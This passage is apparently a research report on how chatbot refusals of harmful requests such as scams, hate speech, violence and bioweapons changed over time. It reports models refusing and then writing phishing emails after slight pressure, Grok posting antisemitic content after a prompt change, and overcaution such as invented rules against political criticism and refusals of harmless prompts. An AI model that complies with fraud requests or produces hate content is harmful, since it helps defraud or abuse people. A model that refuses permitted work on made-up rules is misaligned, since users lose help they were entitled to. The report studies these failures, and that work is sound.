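GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, first told a reporter that it could not write emails to deceive older people into donating to a fake charity. After the reporter added "Please help," it wrote three fundraising emails for a fictional nonprofit, with places to insert links, and described the emails as ethical. A grader who saw only the emails might take them for a safe completion, but a scammer could have used them almost unchanged.

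The chatbots were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then agreed to the same request a few minutes later in a new chat. ChatGPT and Meta AI did the same with a request framed as research for a novel, which Claude and Gemini consistently refused. But in a test on another day, Gemini refused to help one journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher and helped another who made a similar claim.

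Inconsistency matters more for fraud than for many other requests. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a chatbot refuses a scam request 80% of the time and that each new chat is independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

A scammer may need a model to comply only once, because the same phishing email can be sent to thousands of people. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer, because it thinks an attacker would need tailored help over many steps. A refusal rate that offers useful protection against a biological attack could therefore do little to stop a phishing campaign.

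Reuters and Heiding then tested whether the emails worked. They chose nine emails, written by five of the chatbots, from the several dozen that the reporters had generated, and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked. For comparison, the cybersecurity company Proofpoint found a success rate of 5.8% across millions of simulated phishing emails that its clients sent to their own employees.

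The experiment shows that emails from ordinary chatbots can deceive some of the people fraudsters most often target. The comparison doesn't show that chatbots write better scams than people do, because the reporters picked the emails that seemed most likely to work, and retired people may respond differently from employees. The sample was also small. About 12 volunteers clicked, so the true rate for such a group could plausibly be between about 6% and 19%.

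The Reuters experiment is also no basis for ranking the chatbots. Two emails from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude drew clicks, while none from ChatGPT or DeepSeek did, but Reuters did not design the experiment to compare chatbots and did not include Gemini in it. Clicks measure how persuasive the emails were, not how readily each chatbot agreed to write them.

### Has fraud help become easier or harder to get?

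There is little evidence of how compliance with these requests has changed over time. OpenAI knew by March 2023 that GPT-4 was useful for drafting phishing emails, and said it had trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. Ramsey's *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams?* describes how ChatGPT and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, both produced scam messages in an early test by Which?, a British consumer organization. GPT-5 also produced scam messages in 2025.

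These tests show that OpenAI had not solved the problem after more than two years of work on it. They used different prompts, so their results can't be compared to tell whether the failure rate rose or fell. Aviv Ovadya, who had helped test GPT-4 before its release, told Reuters that it was frustrating to have been unable to do more.

The Reuters results also began to go out of date once Google responded to them. Google said that some of Gemini's answers broke its policies and that it had retrained the chatbot and added safeguards, but declined to give details. Checking whether this and later updates worked would require running the same prompts on 2026 models, enough times to measure how often each model refuses. The test would also need legitimate requests from charities, shops and real phishing trainers, to measure over-refusal.

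OpenAI's regular scores do not fill this gap, because they presumably combine fraud with other nonviolent crimes. A model's score could improve because it refuses more requests about drugs or stolen goods, even if it still writes fake charity appeals.

### When the model can send the message

Many chatbots can now act as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks for a user. In an email scam, an agent might find recipients, send the emails and handle the replies, as well as write the text. In September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to carry out harmful tasks as an agent, such as committing fraud.

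This statement is based on tests that score actions as well as words. In some of them, ChatGPT uses plugins, which connect it to other services. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Sol was generally better than its predecessor at recognizing harm in such requests and avoiding harmful actions.

The statement compares Astra with one earlier model on difficult examples, so it does not show how reliably Astra refuses to commit fraud. It is still more informative about fraud than the general category scores, because OpenAI tested the kind of help that could replace much of a scammer's work.

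Agents may also have a better chance of recognizing fraud than chatbots that only write text. A request for one fundraising appeal from a lunch club gives the model little evidence of fraud. The deception is much easier to see if the user also asks it to send the appeal under three different club names and direct all the payments to one personal account. However, an agent that still missed the fraud would do more damage than a chatbot, because it would be contacting victims itself.

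## What happened with hate speech, extremism and violent attacks?

Hate speech is hard to recognize from its wording alone, because people use the same words to abuse others and to report, study or mock the abuse. OpenAI's scores on hate and extremism changed sharply each time it revised its tests, and most outside tests covered each model only once, so the evidence shows no overall trend in either category. The rules on violence have changed more clearly. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would tell all users less about past mass attacks.

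### Why hate speech is hard to score

A grader who looked only at wording would misjudge some answers to requests involving hate speech. An answer can contain slurs when a museum curator asks for a translation of a Nazi poster for an exhibition, a moderator asks which of 200 comments are racist, a novelist asks for a bigoted character's lines, a comedian asks for a parody of that character, or a gay writer describes himself with a word that others use as an insult. The grader would count these answers as failures and would miss a politely worded argument that some ethnic group is naturally dishonest.

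Models make similar mistakes. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of open-weight models, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a prompt that only expressed pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

Automatic graders also disagree about what counts as harmful. The audit's two judging models, a Llama and a Qwen, agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless prompts (r = 0.99), but much less on how often it complied with harmful ones (r = 0.36). On ToxiGen, the audit's hate speech dataset, the Llama judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as harmful compliance, while the Qwen judge rated 1.12% that way. Over about 125,700 hateful prompts, that is roughly 140 harmful answers versus 1,400. The judges disagreed mainly about answers that carried a disclaimer or gave indirect help.

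A hand check of 50 disputed answers doesn't settle which judge was right. Al Hasan and Biswas report that a human agreed with the Llama judge on 47 of them and with the Qwen judge on 41. If the two judges had labeled every answer differently, the human could have agreed with at most one of them on each answer, so the two counts could not add up to more than 50.

### Successive models on the same dataset

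ToxiGen does allow a comparison between generations. These are the Llama judge's results for models of similar size:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.62% | 0.03% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 0.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61% | 0.11% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 3.24% | 0.02% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.67% | 0.02% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32% | 0.01% |

Llama's over-refusal more than doubled in one generation and then halved in the next. Al Hasan and Biswas call the family's behavior stable, but they compare the first model with the last and leave out the peak between them. Llama's harmful compliance rose with each generation, though the total increase is much smaller than the gap between the two judges' results. Qwen hardly changed. All six models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so these results provide little evidence about recent frontier models.

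The audit also reports that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. That finding depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which complied with 8.99% of hateful prompts about mental disability. Across the other models in the results table, average compliance was about 0.36% for mental disability and 0.28% for physical disability, compared with 0.39% for Jewish people and 0.47% for women. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied less often with prompts about mental disability than with prompts about any other group.

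The evidence of over-refusal is stronger because the judges agreed about it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, almost twice its average. A filter triggered by a group's name will often block members of that group from talking about themselves.

### Three ADL tests that don't form a series

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, has tested chatbots repeatedly. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 conversations about anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas, held from August to October 2025. The scores ranged from 80 out of 100 for Claude to 21 for Grok, according to Swindle's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*.

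The models generally had the most trouble with extremist material and were more reliable at refuting old tropes, such as Jewish control of the banks. Of the tasks, they did worst at summarizing documents, because they sometimes repeated a document's case for a hateful theory without objecting to it. The ADL counts this as a failure to counter hatred, but a researcher who needed an accurate summary of a propaganda pamphlet might consider it a correct answer. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model writes abuse on request, although some models did, producing video scripts that blamed economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks".

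The OECD's *ADL Uncovers Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias in Major AI Models* (2025) records an earlier ADL test of four models in March 2025. In July 2026, the ADL found that leading chatbots all rejected antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. The three tests used different questions and different sets of models, so FAR.AI's persuasion test is still the best evidence of change over time on extremism.

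### Political criticism and calls for violence

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines how models respond to requests for political criticism and for content about violence against governments. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models from six developers in March 2026. Meta was one of the six but had no role in the research.

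The researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each, they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They wrote seven direct requests and sent each one to ten models, five times for every target. This made 14,000 attempts, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. They queried the models in English from Australia, with the cloud providers' optional content filters switched off.

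Two of the requests concerned violence. One asked for a reasoned argument that violence against the target was justified, and the other for a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing it. Models refused these requests 92–94% of the time, with no significant difference between the two groups of countries. The Board also counted an answer as a refusal if it said violence could not be justified, so these rates include some replies that engaged with the question.

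Six of the ten models refused more than 97% of the violent requests. Gemini 3 Flash refused 72% and Grok 4 Fast 73%, but they complied with different tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a justification of violence in 46% of attempts, drawing on ideas such as the right to revolution. Grok 4 Fast did so in 18%, but wrote a violent limerick in 35%. Some of this compliance may be harmless, since an essay on when people may overthrow a tyrant is a standard exercise in political philosophy.

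Gemini 3 Pro refused 96% of the violent requests, although it had complied with nearly every request in FAR.AI's persuasion test a month earlier. A model can evidently refuse to write an argument for violence but still try to persuade a particular person to commit it.

The results were very different for political criticism. The models refused 14% of requests for protest flyers or satirical poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%, respectively. It sometimes claimed to have a rule against criticizing any political leader, yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. It tested no earlier versions of these models, so the study cannot show whether any of them had become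 stricter.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok's behavior in July 2025 shows how quickly compliance in one category of harm can change without retraining. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes how, on July 8, Grok's X account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

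xAI blamed a software update from the night before. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, it said the update had accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions. These made Grok echo what users were posting on X, including extremist views. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause, according to the news service JNS.

xAI first deleted posts and began screening for hate speech before Grok posted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It also suspended Grok's posting. The technology site Maginative reports that xAI later removed the outdated code and, in the company's words, "refactored the entire system". xAI promised to publish the new system prompt as well, a promise it had already made after an earlier episode in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide".

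xAI's explanation fits the speed of the change, since a developer cannot retrain a large model overnight. But the explanation comes from xAI's own investigation, and it does not fully clear the model. Instructions to match the tone of other users should not be enough to make a well-trained model praise Hitler. Czopek concludes that Grok's training and the posts it drew on probably contributed along with its instructions. The ADL's index, which placed Grok last, began testing the following month, so removing the faulty code had not made Grok good at countering antisemitism.

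### New limits on weapons and past attacks

Answering a request for help with violence, unlike producing hate speech, can give someone practical help with an attack. OpenAI's fast models had already become stricter about such requests by August 2026. The measures OpenAI announced on October 30 go further and apply to some questions that are not requests for help.

Only one of them is specific to teenagers:

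| Measure | Adults | Users ChatGPT treats as under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks and attackers | Always | Always |
| Less practical information about weapons and security systems | Only if recent chats show warning signs | Even without warning signs |
| ChatGPT can end a chat that fixates on violence | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats | Yes | Yes |

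An adult with no worrying history who asks how a rifle works should therefore see no change, but an adult who asks how a past attacker obtained one will get less detail than before. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct attacks or compare in detail how much harm they did, but it will still discuss the effects on victims and the warning signs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager can restore the adult rules by proving their age.

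According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the mass-attack rule is stricter than OpenAI's usual "meaningful facilitation" test because it bars details even if they are available elsewhere online. The restriction on comparing death tolls suggests OpenAI is worried about people who admire past attackers and want to imitate or outdo them.

The announcement followed months of criticism. Tangermann, in *Even After Two Massacres, OpenAI Still Hasn’t Stopped ChatGPT From Helping Plan*, reports that ChatGPT had been implicated in two mass shootings and that a Mother Jones investigation found it still readily gave advice on planning one. OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that it was training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical and political discussion of violence from real threats. 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman Apologizes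 to British Columbia Community* reports that statement alongside an apology from OpenAI's chief executive over violence in the Canadian province. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters story, links the October limits to growing scrutiny of AI companies' role in detecting threats.

OpenAI disclosed that it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals are rising. In one case OpenAI cited, Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over messages about killing his son and attacking police. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that investigators received only his side of the conversation.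 If so, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had helped or discouraged him.

### Do stricter rules suppress legitimate speech?

The free-expression objection is that a model that refuses too much can silence lawful speech on a very large scale. Many businesses build their products on the same few models, so one developer's restriction can reach users who have never heard of it. Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, argues from the Oversight Board's results that models are spreading repressive governments' speech restrictions to people elsewhere. For example, people in Brisbane planning a lawful protest about China may get less help than people planning one about Chile. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls this censorship and considers it better documented than the Federal Trade Commission's concern about ideologically distorted answers.

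Defenders of strict rules can reply that limits on violent content don't require limits on criticism. The Oversight Board itself holds that platforms should remove posts that incite violence, and its results support the distinction. Llama 4 Maverick refused 91% of the violent requests but none of the requests to criticize the permissive governments, and the figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 96% and 1%. Both models refused to criticize restrictive governments much more often, but their strictness on violence can't explain that, because they refused violent requests at about the same rate for both groups of countries.

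This reply is weaker for OpenAI's rule on past attacks, which restricts factual history. A journalist checking how a killer evaded a background check and a legislator trying to close the loophole both have good reasons to ask. OpenAI can answer that they will find the facts in court records and news archives, but so will a would-be attacker. The rule's benefit therefore depends mostly on whether a chatbot that discusses massacres at length encourages people who are already fixated on them. OpenAI could reduce this drawback by giving verified researchers fuller answers, as it does in biology and cybersecurity, but the limits as announced apply whatever a user's reason for asking.

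## What caused the differences?

OpenAI's October 2026 limits on discussing past attacks followed months of public criticism, so their cause is fairly clear. Most of the other changes have several plausible causes. Governments passed laws about some kinds of harm, developers promised stronger safeguards for dangerous capabilities, customers complained about refusals, and OpenAI changed how it trains models to respond to harmful requests. These causes would affect different categories at different times, so they can be tested against the record.

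### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Where compliance should change | When it should change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | In the matters a law names | Near the law's passage or enforcement | Companies under the same law move in opposite directions |
| Capability thresholds | Stricter in covered domains only, such as biology and cybersecurity | With the first model a developer treats as having reached the threshold | Similar tightening before the threshold or outside the covered domains |
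| Commercial demand | Looser where refusals lose customers | After complaints or a competitor's move | Features that customers want stay blocked |
| Training | In several categories at once, including some the developer did not mean to change | With a new training method or model version | Changes that closely match an announced policy |

These explanations overlap. A law can lead a company to adopt thresholds, and the company may then retrain the model to apply them. Training therefore counts as a separate explanation only where a new method changed the results by itself, or where the effects went beyond what the developer had decided.

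### Laws mostly followed the changes

| Date | Legal event | Related change in the models |
|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2025 | President Trump signs the Take It Down Act | OpenAI had ruled out sexual deepfakes in February |
| July 10, 2025 | The European Commission publishes its code of practice | Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 protections in May; OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17 |
| September 29, 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Both companies already had biology safeguards |
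| October 13, 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's responses to distress on October 3 |
| August 2, 2026 | The EU begins enforcing its rules for advanced models | Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks the same month |
| December 2, 2026 | An EU ban on AI-made sexual deepfakes takes effect | Grok's failures had come early in the year |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four risks that the code's signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation (CSET, 2025). Products became stricter on biology and hacking, which the list covers. OpenAI's models loosened for a time on sexual content and gore, which are not on the list.

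This explanation fits the subjects better than the dates. Anthropic introduced its biological safeguards before the code existed, although developers may have acted in anticipation, since the EU had already adopted the AI Act in 2024. But the code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it sets its criteria before deciding on a release, and does not specify which questions about viruses a model should refuse.

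California's SB 53 came later still. Its text, archived in the AI policy collection AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, but it covers only extreme risks. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. The law excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

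SB 53 may still preserve safeguards that it did not create. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it would be difficult to abandon biology safeguards quietly.

Legal pressure from the EU code evidently did not produce the same behavior in every company's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all voiced support for the code, which lists harmful manipulation among its four risks. But by February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly stopped trying to persuade people to commit serious crimes in FAR.AI's persuasion test, while Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time.

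That comparison dates from before enforcement. Until August 2026, the European Commission could hold technical discussions with developers about their risk management but couldn't use its enforcement powers. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced the change. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Any effect of enforcement would therefore appear only in the most recent models. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August, which at least shows that the start of enforcement did not make every safeguard stricter.

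For sexual images of real people, legal enforcement came after the worst known failures. The Take It Down Act was already law when people used Grok to undress strangers in photographs, but it covers the people who publish such images and the platforms that host them, not the models that make them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the first conviction came in April 2026. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platforms' duties in May.

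The EU's new ban goes further because it covers the systems that generate the images. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a prohibition on systems that create nude images of real people or remove clothes from existing photographs, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the ban applies to providers of general-purpose systems as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps. The ban was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that EU governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) links the ban to the Grok scandal.

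Self-harm is the category in which a law most closely matches a change in the models. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) summarizes a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for suicidal users and report every year to a state office. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) covers operators' duties to users they know are minors, such as reminding them at least every three hours to take a break and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

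OpenAI's October 2025 update came ten days before California enacted SB 243, but legislators had proposed the bill in January, so OpenAI had time to prepare for it. The company was also under public scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, and the dates don't show how much each pressure contributed to the update. The law seems to have had little influence on later rises and falls in performance. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm almost ten months after the bill became law. Requiring a protocol can make a company pay attention to a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that each new model will handle it better.

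The legal duties towards known minors may also have encouraged OpenAI to treat teenagers and adults differently. But they can't fully explain why it began predicting users' ages, because a company that wanted to do only what the law required could have avoided learning which users were minors.

These laws cover some categories, such as fraud, only narrowly. SB 53 covers theft by false pretense only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision and causes damage on a catastrophic scale. A phishing email that a person requests and sends is far outside that definition.

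### Thresholds fit biology best

If capability thresholds caused the tightening, it should begin when a developer first treats a model as having reached a threshold, and it should be limited to the domains the thresholds cover. The changes in biology largely fit this pattern. ChatGPT agent, the first model that OpenAI treated as High, gave about half as many unsafe answers as o4-mini on one difficult set of biology prompts. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests on Fable 5 when it judged the underlying model much closer to the next threshold than earlier models were.

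Thresholds explain the changes in cybersecurity less well. The reasoning models had already become much stricter before the threshold applied to them, and the tightening in July 2026 came almost entirely from filters. Thresholds therefore explain the safeguards around these models better than they explain the models' own refusals.

Companies with thresholds can also differ in how strict they are. Google has thresholds too, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Google model card warning that versions of Gemini due within months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused few of the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused all of them. Google may have thought its model less dangerous, or it may have drawn the line between research and weapons work differently.

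GPT-5.5 Instant is the best single example supporting the idea that models became stricter on weapons and looser on sex for the same reason. It was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and cybersecurity, and its scores on sexual content and gore fell significantly in the same release. Perhaps OpenAI concentrated its safety work on biology and cybersecurity and neglected sexual content and gore.

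The surrounding releases make this explanation less convincing. Most of the fall in the sexual-content score came with GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI did not treat as High. The May update then reversed the fall, though OpenAI presumably still treated the model as High. The slower reasoning models, which had been treated as High since GPT-5, showed no comparable decline.

There is also little evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant itself became stricter on weapons. Its main results table has no biology row, and the improvement on nonviolent crime could be due to chance. OpenAI reported that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.3 Instant, though it was still revising that test and called the results directional. The High rating in cybersecurity came from tests at the model's highest reasoning setting, but ChatGPT runs the model at a low one, so the rating is weak evidence of how its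 everyday answers had changed.

Even without these complications, one release could not show what lowered the sexual-content score, because a new model differs from its predecessor in its data, training methods and many other respects. To isolate the effect of thresholds, OpenAI would have to train two versions of a model that differed only in their biology and cybersecurity training, and test both on every category.

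### Commercial demand pulls in both directions

Refusals lose developers the most business when a customer has a legitimate request and can take it to a competitor. Commercial demand should therefore make models more willing to help with security work, professional biology and adult fiction, while they continue to refuse requests for help with bioweapons, which almost no legitimate customers make.

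In August 2026, for example, Anthropic removed most of Fable 5's biology blocks. The model had not become less capable, so a lower assessment of its abilities is unlikely to be the reason. Anthropic said it wanted to reduce false alarms. That would help keep scientists as customers, but a developer with no interest in revenue might also want scientists to get answers, so the change does not show whether revenue or helping scientists mattered more.

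In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Daybreak program serves vetted professionals without loosening the model's restrictions for everyone. This kind of split seems to result from thresholds and commercial demand together, since the threshold gives the company a reason to restrict the public product and demand gives it a reason to sell a less restricted one to customers it trusts.

Adult erotica is the clearest evidence against a simple commercial explanation. Users had asked for it, but OpenAI shelved its planned adult mode, reportedly in part because investors objected. OpenAI had a commercial interest in both pleasing its subscribers and keeping its investors, and here the two conflicted.

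Commercial aims can also make a model more compliant with harmful requests by accident. Users wanted a less preachy chatbot, so OpenAI tried to cut needless caveats from GPT-5.3 Instant's responses. This may also have weakened the model's refusals of erotica, an effect OpenAI did not want.

CSET argues more generally that companies that set their own level of acceptable risk may put commercial interests ahead of caution. This is plausible but hard to test. A direct test would need figures on how many customers leave after refusals in each category. System cards instead report how often models refuse harmless requests, which is a poor measure of commercial pressure because a developer could tolerate a high rate in a category few customers care about while working hard to reduce a much lower rate in programming.

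### What changed when OpenAI stopped training for refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion paper provides unusually good evidence about cause because it includes a controlled experiment. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same mix of other training data. They trained one version to learn when to refuse and the other to give as much help as it safely could. They also compared o3, which had learned to refuse, with GPT-5's reasoning model, which had learned safe completions, but those two models differ in many other ways.

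All four answered about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. More than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, and the others covered erotica, hate speech and private information. Another model classified each prompt by the user's apparent intent, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. These were the changes in safety with the newer method:

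| Apparent intent | Controlled pair | From o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Little change | Improved |
| Dual-use | Improved | Improved by 9 percentage points |
| Malicious | Little change | Improved by 10 percentage points |

In the controlled pair, the new method made answers safer mainly when the user's intent was unclear. GPT-5 also became much safer on plainly malicious requests, so a large part of that gain probably had another cause. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models learn the method more effectively. The experiment can't rule this out because the method was tested on only one kind of model.

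The effects also varied by category. The safe-completion version improved most on dual-use requests about wrongdoing and on malicious requests for hate speech. On malicious requests about wrongdoing, it did slightly worse than the version trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly minor, because the method reduced the severity of unsafe answers overall.

Helpfulness scores rose for every kind of request, and by more than a full point for malicious ones. A flat refusal scores 1, while an answer that offers safety information or a legitimate alternative can score 2 or 3, so the increase doesn't mean the model helped more people commit crimes.

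On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two controlled versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. Of the answers that broke the policy, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI could therefore allow more discussion of biology while reducing the most dangerous help, a combination that can't be shown on a simple scale from strict to permissive.

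Human reviewers reached similar conclusions when they compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers assessed the answers to each prompt without knowing which model had written them. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. The controlled pair gave similar results, with 90% and 87% of answers rated safe. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to adopt the method.

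### Filtering weapons data before training

A model can also give less dangerous help because it knows less. Before training, developers can search the data for dangerous documents and remove them.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of ordinary science, programming or prose.

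The drop looks tiny, but each question had four options, so a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which corresponds to a drop in k from 11.6% to 7.7%. By this measure, it removed a third of the harmful knowledge. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a frontier model.

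O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could teach a model the knowledge that had been filtered out of its training data. They removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their strictest filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training because they contained at least two terms from a list. They then trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this added training at least ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its training had left out.

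Filtering training data probably works for some categories of harm and not for others. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models resist toxic requests. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance can emerge without any particular fact. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning how to grow a dangerous virus but could not remove its ability to write an insult, a sex scene or a convincing fundraising email. Biology would then differ from most other categories technically as well as in how dangerous it is.

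Filtering's contribution to the refusals that users see is less clear. A model that lacks knowledge may give a wrong or vague answer instead of refusing, so refusal counts could miss the effect. But filtering can also change refusals indirectly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, after refusal training on health questions, models that had never seen the filtered-out material refused such questions substantially more often than ordinary models did.

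Developers say little about what they filter. OpenAI said in a model card that it had removed harmful data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training of an open-weight model (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work.

Trusted access suggests that filtering the training data is not the main reason for the strictest refusals. If Anthropic had removed all the relevant biology from the data, Mythos could not give vetted scientists the help that Fable, the same underlying model, does not give the public. The same reasoning applies to Astra, which writes exploits for some users but not others.

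Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that stores each kind of dual-use knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can then delete. With four such parts, one training run yields 16 versions of the model, depending on which parts are deleted. Anthropic has tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters but has not used it in any production Claude model, so it can't explain any past change in compliance.

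### Side effects that developers did not want

OpenAI's reports describe several changes that look accidental. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the fast version of GPT-5 in August 2025, the new model did significantly better on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, which OpenAI credited to safe-completion training. But it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the failures on sexual content and judged them low in severity, and the company said it would work on both problems.

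Something besides safe completions probably contributed to the new model's decline on hate, because safe completions improved the handling of malicious hate requests in the controlled experiment. The episode resembles the one in spring 2026, when crime scores improved while sexual-content scores fell, but it happened nine months earlier and the fast model had no High rating. This is further evidence that such a split did not require thresholds.

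*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports that models use a common mechanism to produce different types of harmful text. The researchers deleted some of the weights involved, which are numbers a model learns in training, and measured how far harmful output fell before the model lost too much general knowledge. As harmful output fell, refusals rose in models that had received safety training and fell in models that had not.

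If several categories depend on the same mechanism, training aimed at one could affect the others. This fits the releases of November 2025 and May 2026, in which almost every score improved. A shared mechanism doesn't explain why a model would become stricter on crime and looser on sex at the same time, so some of the training must have affected particular categories. The experiments also used open models such as Llama and Mistral, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT.

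The strongest sign of a side effect is that scores on sexual content involving minors fell along with scores on adult content in spring 2026. The lapse SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was probably also an accident. Unintended changes can therefore occur even in the categories developers watch most closely, though developers have more reason to find and fix them there before release.

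### Did the tests change more than the models?

Much of the apparent change in compliance could come from changes in how OpenAI defined and measured it, rather than in how the models behaved. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing in 2025, merged its hate and harassment categories in 2026, and kept replacing its test prompts and graders.

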